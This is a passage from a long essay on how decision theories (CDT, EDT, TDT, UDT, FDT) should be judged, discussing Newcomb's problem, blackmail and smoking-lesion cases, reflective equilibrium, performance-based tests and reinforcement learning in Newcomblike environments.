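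Supporters of TDT have also had to limit its scope. Suppose a predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who follows TDT and fills it for everyone else. TDT agents do badly, but anyone can invent a case like this against any theory. One commenter imagined a rule that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a superbeing that rewards people for following it. Yudkowsky's solution was to test theories only on *fair* problems, where the outcome depends on what you do and what others predict you will do, not on how you decide.

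The post describes two problems that seem to meet this condition and still favour CDT over TDT. In one, Omega has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the simulated agent took that box alone. A real TDT agent reasons that she and the simulated agent will choose alike, so she takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can work out that the opaque box contains the money, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

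In the other, you may take only one of ten boxes. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent was least likely to choose, or the lowest-numbered such box if there was a tie. The best a TDT agent can do is choose at random, which gives her a 10% chance of winning. Everyone else can predict this, so they take box 1 and get the money.

Commenters argued about whether these problems are fair, since only the TDT agent has to wonder whether she is the one in the simulation. One noticed that the ten-box problem works against any theory if Omega simulates a follower of that theory instead. So every theory has a counterexample, if a counterexample is just a possible case where the theory's followers win less than other people.

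A supporter of TDT can say that a counterexample requires more than this. The agent must have had a better choice available, and the TDT agent with ten boxes didn't. But causal theorists defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem in much the same way. They say that a two-boxer who found the opaque box empty would have done even worse by taking it alone. Allan Gibbard and William Harper wrote that if a good predictor richly rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, answers that it must be rational to do what brings such rewards. By that standard, it would be rational to follow almost any theory except TDT in the ten-box problem.

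The argument from generality is therefore sound but incomplete, because someone still has to show that the theory's advice in the idealised case is wrong.

### Leaving no room for exceptions

Some people think an extreme case is clearer than a moderate one. If a predictor is right 90% of the time, you may suspect that you are among the 10% of people it gets wrong. That suspicion is harder to maintain if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time.

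Suppose a predictor reads 80% of people perfectly and guesses about the other 20%, so it is 90% accurate overall. An agent who was sure she was hard to read would take both boxes whether she followed EDT or CDT. If a predictor of this kind were 99.99% accurate, only one person in 5,000 would be hard to read, and an agent would need very good evidence to conclude that she was that person.

How much this matters depends on the payoffs. With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, an EDT agent takes both boxes only if she thinks the predictor's accuracy *about her* is below 50.05%. If q is her probability of being hard to read, the accuracy she expects is 1 − q/2, so q would have to be above 99.9%. Even against the 90% predictor, she would need very strong evidence that she is an exception. If the opaque box instead contains at most $1,500, she takes both boxes when q is above one third. Against the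 90% predictor, q starts at 20%, so she needs evidence that is only twice as likely if she is hard to read as if she isn't, and a hunch might be enough. Against the 99.99% predictor, the evidence would have to be about 2,500 times as likely.

Players can look for other ways out. One commenter pointed out that a player could make their choice unpredictable by letting a Geiger counter decide. Another thought that Omega's power is useful in a thought experiment when it simply forces the player to keep to the rules, and useless when the story sets Omega against the player. The ten-box problem sets Omega against the player.

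The trouble is that a very accurate predictor also gives people a new reason to doubt the story. Slezak quotes the philosopher Phyllis McKay, who argues that such extraordinary reliability should make you less sure that your choice has no influence on the box. You might come to suspect clever cheating. Suppose a CDT agent thinks there is a probability c that the predictor will secretly empty the opaque box if she reaches for both and fill it if she doesn't. Otherwise, the contents are fixed, and the box is full with probability p. Then

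one box: c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × p × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − c) × p × $1,000,000

She takes one box whenever c is above 0.1%. Most people who watched a predictor get 9,999 guesses out of 10,000 right would probably put the chance of cheating higher than that. So some people drawn to one box in the extreme case may be reasoning causally about a story they don't quite believe.

The storyteller can rule out cheating by stipulation, but she could just as well stipulate Neal's condition that R doesn't change with what you know about yourself. That condition closes the original loophole even if the predictor is only 90% accurate. Extreme accuracy helps readers who forget the stipulations, but makes the story harder to believe.

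### The ideal before the approximation

The arguments so far treat extreme cases as tests of existing theories. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, have a different reason for starting with them. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to ensure that AI systems more capable than humans act in human interests. Such a system might face situations that nobody had tested or imagined, so good test results would not be enough reason to trust it. They mention an experiment that used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

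They conclude that we should first work out what the best decision would be for an agent with unlimited computing power, and only then design limited agents that approximate it. Nobody could run the ideal procedure, but someone who can't say in theory what makes a decision best is probably not ready to build a system that looks for good decisions in practice.

A deterministic program takes only one of its available actions, but to compare them we need to know what would happen if it took each of the others. Soares and Fallenstein argue that neither standard theory gives the right answer.

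EDT agents evaluate an act by conditioning on it. If an accurate description of an agent's program implies that the agent won't take an act, that act has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Adding some uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent will almost certainly take a poor option, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had disrupted its hardware. Given that it takes the best option, its hardware is probably damaged, so that option looks worse than it is.

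They also describe how someone could exploit an EDT agent. A company in which the agent has invested has a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict the agent finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. She explains all this in the message. Given the message, paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one, so an EDT agent pays $100 million to avoid the bad news. An agent that always pays gets the message 99.6% of the time and expects to lose $100.2 million. Paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal, so an agent that always refuses expects to lose only $0.6 million.

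CDT agents have a different weakness. Suppose the researcher can release a virus that will cost both her and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so she releases the virus. She would not release it if she knew the agent would refuse to pay.

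Soares and Fallenstein argue that an intelligent CDT agent would only partly fix this problem by rewriting itself. Before anyone copies its code, the agent has causal reasons to become the sort of agent that refuses to pay. But if the researcher has already copied the code when the agent gets a chance to change itself, the agent treats her model of the original program as something it can't affect, even if she hasn't yet decided what to do. If the modelled agent would pay, the threat will come anyway, so the agent does better by remaining able to pay. If the modelled agent would refuse, the agent has no reason to change. It therefore leaves itself as it is, and under some assumptions it would even give up $49 million to avoid the change.

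Their proposed ideal is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai suggested on LessWrong in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the best policy for responding to whatever it might observe, and counts the effects of that policy wherever somebody runs or predicts its algorithm. It therefore refuses to pay in all three blackmail cases.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that UDT is unfinished. One version searches for proofs of statements such as "if the agent follows this policy, it gets this outcome". Since a false statement implies everything, a proof that a program will not follow some policy also yields a proof that following it leads to the best outcome. They also mention an awkward case in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars if the total is at most 10. If a human knows that the UDT agent can predict her, she writes 9, and the agent can do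 no better than write 1.

None of this depends on perfect prediction. Soares and Fallenstein assume it for simplicity, and point out that cooperation still seems prudent against an opponent who matches your choice 90% of the time. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, you get 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if you alone defect and 0 if you alone cooperate. Against such an opponent, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. (A causal theorist would reject this calculation, because it conditions the opponent's move on yours.)

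Their argument is stronger as advice about designing agents than as an argument against CDT. As they acknowledge, a CDT agent building another agent will make it refuse to pay, provided no one has a copy of its code yet. A causal theorist can agree and still defend paying once the virus is out, just as she can approve of a disposition to one-box without approving of one-boxing itself.

It is also uncertain whether the ideal would be a good guide for limited agents. In the numbers game, the UDT agent loses money because it is the better predictor. An agent with less computing power might do better because it couldn't work out what the human will write. Moving closer to the ideal in one respect could therefore make an agent worse off, though this doesn't show that Soares and Fallenstein were wrong to look for an ideal. Soares, at least, continued in this direction with FDT, which is similarly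 unfinished.

### Whether realistic versions mislead

Slezak goes further than the other defenders of idealised cases. He thinks Newcomb's problem is puzzling because your choice matches something already in the past without any cause to explain the match. Realistic versions mislead, in his view, because they supply a cause, which replaces the puzzling feature with an ordinary one and changes the problem. He compares supplying a cause to calculating when Achilles overtakes the tortoise in Zeno's paradox, which doesn't show what was wrong with Zeno's argument.

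Slezak's main target is the common-cause version, in which an earlier state of your brain causes both the prediction and your choice. He objects that this leaves a gap between the state the predictor scans and the decision. To Slezak, Simon Burgess, who defends two-boxing, seems to use this gap to outwit the predictor by committing to one box and then taking both. But a reliable predictor would have foreseen this too. Slezak compares the player to the servant in Somerset Maugham's story who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night.

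He concludes that Newcomb's problem is a game against yourself, and that it resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). You choose the opposite of what the demon predicts, and the demon predicts what you choose, so you choose the opposite of what you choose. On this view, there is no right choice, and we can learn nothing about rational decisions from the problem.

The contradiction comes from the strategy that Slezak gives the player. Somebody who simply takes one box isn't trying to defy the prediction, and would be delighted if the demon had predicted her correctly. There is also no contradiction when a CDT agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, as she expected. The paradox arises only if the player insists on proving the demon wrong and the demon is perfect, but Slezak himself describes it as 95% accurate.

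Slezak also suggests a way to set up the problem in a laboratory. He develops it in a later paper, *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), where he calls the experiment easy to carry out. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. A computer could use that signal to credit the opaque box with a million dollars or leave it empty before the person "makes" the choice.

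This experiment fits badly with the rest of his argument, because the match between the decision and the contents of the box has a cause either way. If the signal is the beginning of the decision, then deciding affects the contents, and a CDT agent will take one box. If the signal comes from an earlier state that leads to the decision, that state is a common cause of both the decision and the contents.

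Even if Slezak is right, his argument is of limited help to someone who wants to justify a new theory. He defends the strange version of the puzzle against its realistic substitutes, but he also thinks it can't support one-boxing or two-boxing. A theorist who accepts his reasons for keeping the puzzle strange would need another way to get a verdict from it.

### When informed people disagree

The most serious weakness of starting from idealised cases is that people who know the arguments still disagree about the cases. *Newcomb's Problem*, a LessWrong post, cites a PhilPapers survey of philosophers in which 61% of specialists in decision theory would take both boxes, 26% would take one, and the rest were uncertain. The post describes one-boxing as the consensus on LessWrong. Each community could use the case to refute the other's favourite theory without giving the other a reason to change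 its mind. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks their account is wrong and why it has struggled to gain support among academic philosophers.

The survey shows that careful people can understand the case, remove the reputations and habits from it, and still not see that CDT has gone wrong. This would be surprising if the flaw were as plain as the defender in the comments thought. The survey doesn't show that two-boxing is right, because people who already favour CDT may be more likely to specialise in decision theory or to stay in the field.

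People agree much more about some other idealised cases. Schwarz reports that almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to give up smoking in the smoking lesion, which seems to count against EDT. But it isn't obvious what EDT recommends here. Its defenders argue that the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge, which you can notice before you decide. Once you know about the urge, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so an EDT agent smokes too (the "tickle defence"). Schwarz doubts that rational people always know their own desires. He describes a version in which carriers of a gene have an overwhelming desire to smoke, and you lack the gene but don't know this. Not smoking would then still be good news, though he isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent.

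If the smoking lesion case is coherent, and if people still agree that you should smoke, it would be the kind of evidence defenders of idealised cases want. But because CDT already recommends smoking, the case can count against EDT without showing that CDT needs replacing.

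## Judging a theory by its reasons or its results instead of by cases

Nearly everyone thinks you should smoke in the smoking lesion. People who start from realistic cases and people who start from idealised ones can both treat that agreement as evidence. They disagree mainly about how strange a case can be before agreement about it stops counting. Others think a theory's justification shouldn't start from verdicts about cases, even undisputed verdicts about ordinary ones. Some of them would look at the reasons behind the verdict, and others at how well each theory's followers do.

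### Reasons before verdicts

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written several essays on decision theory, thinks people often reason backwards, from a conclusion to the reasons for it. He imagines a friend who spent the weekend playing a dice game at a casino. The friend had never played it, and the rules were too complicated for him to work out the odds. It seemed obvious to him that he should play, so he gave the winning outcomes higher probabilities and then calculated that the game was worth playing. The calculation is no reason to play, because he chose the probabilities to fit the answer.

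A more sensible friend might explain that the game costs $1 and pays $3 if a six-sided die comes up even. He has no reason to think any face is more likely than another, so the game is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to him on average. Anyone who doubts his decision can check each step.

DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists behave like the first friend when they start from the conviction that you should cooperate with your copy and then look for a theory that agrees. To judge that you should do something is to judge that you have decisive reasons to do it, so the judgement can't itself be a further reason. Good reasons justify the act without it, and if nobody can find any, a strong conviction doesn't replace them.

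He uses "reason" to mean a consideration that makes an act worth choosing. A reason can be general, such as "if A would certainly cause better consequences than B, prefer A", or particular, such as "my copy will cooperate if and only if I do". He thinks some reasons are compelling without further support.

This goes further than Williamson's worry about overfitting, which was that some verdicts may be wrong. DiGiovanni doesn't think verdicts are data that a theory should fit, though he shares the usual ones and would smoke in the smoking lesion and cooperate with his copy. The reason to smoke seems to be that you shouldn't choose an act merely because it would be good news. The reason to cooperate seems to be that the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same. But acting on that guarantee also looks like choosing an act because it would be good news.

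FDT offers a way to justify cooperating with your copy without treating good news as a reason to act. If you are your decision algorithm, then you are also running in the copy, and in some sense you bring about its choice. DiGiovanni answers that he seems to be a human, not an algorithm. There may be good independent arguments for the algorithmic view, but the wish to justify cooperating isn't one of them. If he found no such argument, and the other arguments for EDT were strong enough, he might accept that good news is a reason to act.

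DiGiovanni cites Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 defence of one-boxing as an example of arguing from reasons. Spohn suggests that when you deliberate in front of the boxes, you discover what you had already decided. On his account, a rational person was committed to one box all along, and this commitment influenced the prediction, so even a CDT agent should take one box. Spohn admits it sounds strange to be committed to something you have never thought about. He compares it to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anyone asked. DiGiovanni doesn't necessarily accept the argument, but we can assess it by asking whether deliberation works this way, without first deciding how many boxes to take.

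If DiGiovanni is right, the 2010 commenter asked for the wrong thing. A chain of cases that ends where CDT "runs into trouble" ends in a verdict, and reaching that verdict gradually doesn't turn it into a reason. But changing one feature at a time could still help us find out which reasons we are responding to.

### A defence of reflective equilibrium

Most philosophers would say they argue from principles as well as verdicts. They use *reflective equilibrium*, which means they start with the principles and verdicts they find plausible, look for conflicts, and revise whichever they are less sure of until everything fits. For example, someone who is attracted to EDT but thinks you should smoke in the smoking lesion problem has to give up one of these views or show that they don't conflict.

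DiGiovanni thinks this method has the same fault. He thinks only reasons can justify a principle, so verdicts and principles can't justify each other, even if we are willing to revise the verdicts. He doesn't object to going back and forth between principles and verdicts to discover reasons, but would prefer not to call that reflective equilibrium.

The best defence, I think, would be wrong to rest on the number of people who share a verdict.

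People sometimes know a reason exists before they know what it is. A mathematician can prove that a large number has factors without finding any of them. Similarly, a strong conviction that you should cooperate with your copy might be evidence of reasons that nobody has yet put into words.

DiGiovanni replies that we would need grounds for trusting the conviction. A chess player's hunches improve because she loses games when they are wrong, but nobody gets that kind of feedback about Newcomb's problem. Nor has anyone shown that their hunches about undiscovered reasons usually turn out to be right, though DiGiovanni would take such a track record seriously. He thinks intuitions about reasons themselves don't need a track record. Someone who calls it arbitrary to give unequal probabilities to symmetrical outcomes isn't predicting anything, so it makes no sense to ask how reliable their predictions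 are.

This last step doesn't seem to follow. Philosophers disagree about whether the wealth of one-boxers is a reason to take one box, just as they disagree about whether to take it. A person can be wrong about what counts as a reason even if she wasn't making a prediction.

A defender of reflective equilibrium can also point out that reasons conflict. In Newcomb's problem, the fixed contents of the box favour taking both boxes, while the wealth of one-boxers favours taking one. We may not learn which reason is stronger by examining each separately. The obvious way to find out is to imagine a case where both apply and ask for a verdict on what to do. DiGiovanni could look for a further reason why one defeats the other, such as Spohn's account of deliberation. But if he doesn't find one, he will have to weigh them by judgement, much as everyone else does.

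His argument is therefore strongest against a theorist who adopts a surprising view, such as that people are algorithms, only because it gives the verdict she wanted. It doesn't show that we can do without verdicts when good reasons conflict.

### Testing theories like treatments

Greene wants the main support for a decision theory to come from how well its followers do, rather than from verdicts about cases or self-evident principles. He proposes to find out how the followers of each theory do and only then ask what principles explain their success. His comparison of idealised cases to drug trials is part of this proposal.

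He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied games such as one in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so they should choose at random, which wins half the time. In practice, a large majority say heads. If 80% of people do, two players will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Saying heads works better than choosing at random, although nobody derived it from axioms, and Schelling thought the best available rule was rational because it worked better.

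One objection is that success depends partly on luck and false beliefs. Someone who drinks poison isn't irrational if she had every reason to think it was water. Greene therefore imagines a world that matches the agent's beliefs. If she thinks something has a 90% chance of happening, we suppose it happens in 90% of trials, and then calculate how well people who decide in different ways do on average. He points out that anyone who says one-boxers get rich is already doing this, since Nozick described only what the player believes about the predictor.

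Greene thinks EDT fails the test even though one-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem, because its success doesn't carry over to a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has again put $1 million in one of them only if it expected you to take that box alone, but now you can see whether the money is there. Once you have looked, your choice gives you no further evidence about the contents, so EDT and CDT agents both take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so they usually leave with $1,000. Someone whose theory recommends taking one box even when she can see inside usually leaves with $1 million.

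This third person can therefore ask an EDT agent the same question that the EDT agent asks a CDT agent, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" If average wealth determines which theory is right, EDT is wrong too. Otherwise, EDT agents can't appeal to their wealth in the original problem.

Greene's method also explains the common verdict on the smoking lesion. Neither a person's choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. If we randomly assigned people to follow different theories, each group would have the same proportion of people with the lesion and the same rate of cancer. People who abstained because of their theory would only miss out on the pleasure of smoking. Greene therefore recommends smoking without relying on the intuition that it is right.

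### Which environments count

Like Yudkowsky, Greene counts only fair tests, in which the rewards don't depend on which theory people use to decide. He compares this to testing a flu drug, where we wouldn't blame the drug if someone had poisoned every patient who took it. Even with this restriction, he suspects that no theory does best in every environment. If he is right, we need to know how much weight to give each environment.

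Schwarz shows why this matters with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon has tried to predict what you would do *in Newcomb's problem*. She put a million in the opaque box if she thought you would two-box there, and nothing if she thought you would one-box. This demon responds to what people would do, so Greene's restriction doesn't exclude her.

Suppose she also offers a transparent box with $1,000, and that she and the original predictor never make mistakes. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge costs nothing, since her prediction was about a different problem, so we can assume everyone takes both.

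| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would one-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Would two-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If a fraction w of these encounters are with the original predictor, one-boxers do better on average when

w × $999,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000,000

which means that w must be above about 50.03%. Schwarz says that neither case is more far-fetched than the other, and that we can't tell which disposition is better without knowing more about the world. A supporter of FDT could reply that an agent who knew how common the two demons were would take this into account. But her best policy would then depend on the same fraction.

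The dispute between realistic and extreme cases returns when we decide how to weight environments. People who want to start from realistic cases might weight each environment by how often people face it. Those who think a theory should cover every possible decision might give environments with predictors as much weight as exams, or more. Greene describes the goal as getting good results across possible worlds, but this leaves open how much weight each world should get.

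Weighting cases by how often they occur helps the realists less than one might expect. If two theories give the same advice in every ordinary decision, only the rare cases determine which has the better average result, however rare they are.

The exception is when one theory is harder to use. How often the strange cases occur then matters a great deal in tests that include limits on time and thinking, which Greene allows for. Suppose that following FDT costs one cent more in effort per decision than following CDT. Against a predictor with 99% accuracy, an FDT agent expects $979,000 more than a CDT agent, so the extra effort is worthwhile only if she meets such a predictor more than once in about 98 million decisions.

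DiGiovanni has a more basic objection. He thinks we can't choose a decision theory by asking which performs best, because the theories disagree about what it means to perform better under uncertainty.

### Acts and policies

Greene's experiments on the bank-account case varied either the act or the agent's decision theory. Anyone who judges by results must similarly choose whether to judge an act or a policy, meaning a standing way of deciding. If both boxes are transparent and you can see the million, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking one, but people who would take both seldom find a million there.

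The philosopher David Gauthier argued for judging by policy in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that a disposition is rational if the choices of someone who has it can be expected to yield at least as much utility as the choices she would make with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is also rational. His model agent, the "constrained maximiser", considers what it would have been best to plan earlier as well as what is best now. She keeps agreements even when breaking them would benefit her more, because others can partly see what she is like and wouldn't make agreements with her if she were disposed to break them.

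This view is attractive because it implies that being rational doesn't make you worse off. Greene thinks it odd to treat someone's rationality as a handicap, alongside false beliefs and bad luck. But he also points out that Gauthier doesn't say *when* we should evaluate the plan. The best plan is to take one box if we evaluate it before the prediction, but to take both if we evaluate it afterwards.

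Edward McClennen suggested using the moment when the agent makes a resolution, but this doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes. Christopher Meacham suggested asking what she would have bound herself to do before she had any evidence. If she reasons causally, she then has to estimate the chance that the prediction hasn't been made yet. With a near-perfect predictor and the usual payoffs, she will two-box if that chance is below 0.1%, and it is hard to know what probability she should assign without evidence. Greene thinks FDT might solve the problem, because an FDT agent doesn't need to know whether the prediction has been made.

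Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes a case called Your Fatal Threat, in which you and I are alone on a desert island and each of us can see what the other is disposed to do. You have a bomb, you always carry out your threats, and you try to make me your slave by threatening to set it off. I can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, since you would then gain nothing by making them. It is clearly rational for me to change myself in this way if I can.

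Now suppose that you make a threat anyway, over something as trivial as a coconut. If I ignore it, we both die. By Gauthier's original standard, ignoring it is rational because it follows from a disposition I was rational to acquire. Parfit disagrees. He thinks I had good reason to make myself disposed to act irrationally, but the act is still irrational when the time comes. Similarly, he argues that it could be rational to make yourself temporarily insane, even if what you then do is not rational.

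According to Greene, Gauthier later retreated to a weaker rule, on which you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. This rule handles Parfit's case, because being blown up is worse than the life you would have had without the disposition. The rescued hitchhiker should also pay under this rule, since he is better off paying than he would have been in the desert. But the rule no longer supports carrying out a threat that has failed when doing so would harm you. Greene counts this against it, because people often do better when others expect them to carry out such threats.

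Parfit's example shows that a good policy can require an act with terrible consequences. It doesn't prove that the act is irrational, since someone who judges by policy could insist that I was rational but unlucky. Few people would easily believe this with the bomb in front of them, though DiGiovanni would want to know why. A natural answer is that nothing I do now can affect whether you threatened me.

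Part of this disagreement may be verbal. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a LessWrong post, insists that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A commenter called this defining your way to victory. In the comments on *Desirable dispositions and rational actions*, someone took the opposite approach, noting that if "rational" means whatever arranges for the best expected winnings, then rationality and winning can't conflict. Neither definition settles what the person on the island should do about the bomb.

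### Objections to FDT as a theory of acts

FDT agents evaluate something close to a policy, but use the result to choose a single act. Schwarz objects to this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public. You can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you will never be in a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

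A commenter objected that the blackmailer would never have threatened someone who was going to refuse, so an FDT agent can't be in this position. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes. Neither mentioned how much the error rate matters. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability e. Those who refuse lose e × $1,000,000 on average and those who pay lose (1 − e) × $1, so refusing is the better policy only if e is below about one in a million. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs 99 cents, so an FDT agent should pay.

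When the predictor is reliable enough, FDT's advice can be hard to accept. In a case adapted from one by the philosopher Will MacAskill, you can see a live bomb in the left-hand box. You will burn to death if you take that box, and spend hours cleaning up glitter if you take the right-hand one. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there only because it expected you to take the right-hand box. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because someone who would take it almost never finds a bomb there. People who use extreme cases against CDT therefore have to deal with one in which intuition goes against FDT.

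Schwarz has another case in which FDT agents seem to do worse even as a group. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. You believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells you to have the child. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and has a much better life. A supporter of FDT might count the people who exist only because their parents followed it, but then the comparison has to include people who were never born.

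He also thinks the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in FDT is serious. The theory's output in a given problem is a mathematical fact, so an agent who supposes a different output is supposing something impossible, and anything follows from an impossibility. It would follow, for example, that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem should hold the outputs for other problems fixed. If those outputs can change too, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of its advantages in another.

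Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents might do better over a lifetime than selfish CDT agents in a world like ours. But he would get the same benefits by changing what agents want. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent, each gets 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets 10. If each cares as much about the other's sentence as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing, and is much better if the other stays silent too. A CDT agent who cares this way therefore stays silent, and one with enough pride refuses to pay blackmail. So we can't tell from good results alone whether to credit an agent's decision theory or her values.

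Yudkowsky and Soares claim FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem. Schwarz thinks each side can define "fair" to suit itself. A causal theorist will say Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

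### Learning by trial and error

One might hope to avoid choosing a measure by letting agents learn from experience. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, NeurIPS machine-learning conference, 2021) studies what happens when simple learning programs face problems like Newcomb's. The programs are *value-based*, meaning they estimate the reward from each act, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try others.

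In these environments, the reward depends on both the program's act and its policy, which is the probabilities with which it chooses each act. For example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it the same every day, and careful driving looks good. But if people know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them, as human drivers reportedly do.

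For Newcomb's problem, suppose that the program takes one box with probability p, and that the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5. The average rewards are then

one box: 10p

both boxes: 5 + 10p

policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But for any given p, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. A program that nearly always one-boxes will occasionally try both boxes and usually get 15, because the predictor is responding to the program's usual behaviour. The program then raises its estimate for two-boxing and does it more often, so the predictor fills the box less often. If the program's behaviour settles, it will take both boxes and earn 5.

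Bell and colleagues proved this in general. If a program's estimates become accurate and it increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a policy that is *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it chooses is the best available given that policy. The program has to keep trying every act to get accurate estimates. If it stops exploring, it may get stuck on one-boxing because it never learns what two-boxing would earn.

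They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists when rewards change smoothly with the policy, but that a program may never settle on it. In a case called Death in Damascus, you choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find you. The best policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that almost always picks the city it currently rates higher can't settle on that policy, so it never settles on any policy.

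Programs that choose more gradually did better in simulations. In a version where dying in Aleppo is less bad than dying in Damascus, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The programs reliably found this policy if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough. But they seemed unable to settle in a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied their probabilities, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. Bell and colleagues suspected that settling was impossible in this game but couldn't prove it.

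These results don't clearly support CDT, even though the program learns to two-box, because they depend on how the predictor works and what the program scores. If the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy of 99%, one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and two-boxing earns 5.1, and the same kind of program learns to one-box. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies tend to settle on the policy that EDT favours. The programmer therefore chooses between scoring acts and scoring policies before the learning starts.

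### An explicit measure of performance

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that people say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes a definition from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a decision theory, for example through education. The measure is

E(U(d)) = average utility if everyone's decision theory were set to d

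This is a causal question about theories, much like Greene's. It differs from asking how rich a theory's current followers are, since they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

Sjölander also proposes his own theory, *personal decision theory* (PDT). He defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect in the population, while a PDT agent chooses the act she expects to be best for her in particular. Suppose smoking is good for 70% of people and bad for the other 30%. CDT agents who know these figures all smoke, and 70% of them do well, while PDT agents who know which group they belong to all do well.

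He assumes that agents have correct beliefs of the kind their theory uses, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. He then proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, and PDT at least as well as any theory. The result for PDT is less impressive than it sounds, because agents with correct beliefs of the kind PDT uses know exactly what each act would bring them. Many causal theorists would also say that CDT already tells agents to use what they know about themselves.

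Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because your decision theory may influence the prediction as well as your act. Let x be the small prize and z the large one, and suppose that CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one. Write Δ for how much likelier the predictor would be to forecast two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Then

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − zΔ

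so CDT does better only if Δ is below x/z. With the usual prizes, this is 0.1%, and a predictor that responds even slightly to people's decision theories makes EDT the better one to teach.

But a predictor can be very accurate even if Δ is zero. Suppose it looks only at people's age and education, which happen to be excellent guides to whether they one-box. If the policy-maker trains everyone in EDT, they will all take one box, but their age and past education will be the same as before, and so will the predictions. Everyone will lose $1,000. So we can't tell from the predictor's accuracy, R, alone which theory does better by Sjölander's measure. We also need to know whether its predictions would change if people started to decide differently.

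Greene similarly argues that if someone made the prediction before you were born, your decision theory can't have influenced it, so an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced you and not your rationality. A supporter of FDT wouldn't exclude such cases, because she thinks an accurate prediction can depend on her decision procedure without being an effect of it.

Sjölander's measure lets two people state exactly what they disagree about when one claims that EDT wins and the other that CDT does. But it applies to one problem at a time, and a policy-maker choosing a theory for a whole population would still have to estimate how often people meet predictors and what those predictors respond to.

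## Raising a predictor's accuracy from chance to certainty

The 2010 commenter asked for the predictor's accuracy to be raised step by step. This takes only a little algebra, and people in the thread did part of it within a few replies.

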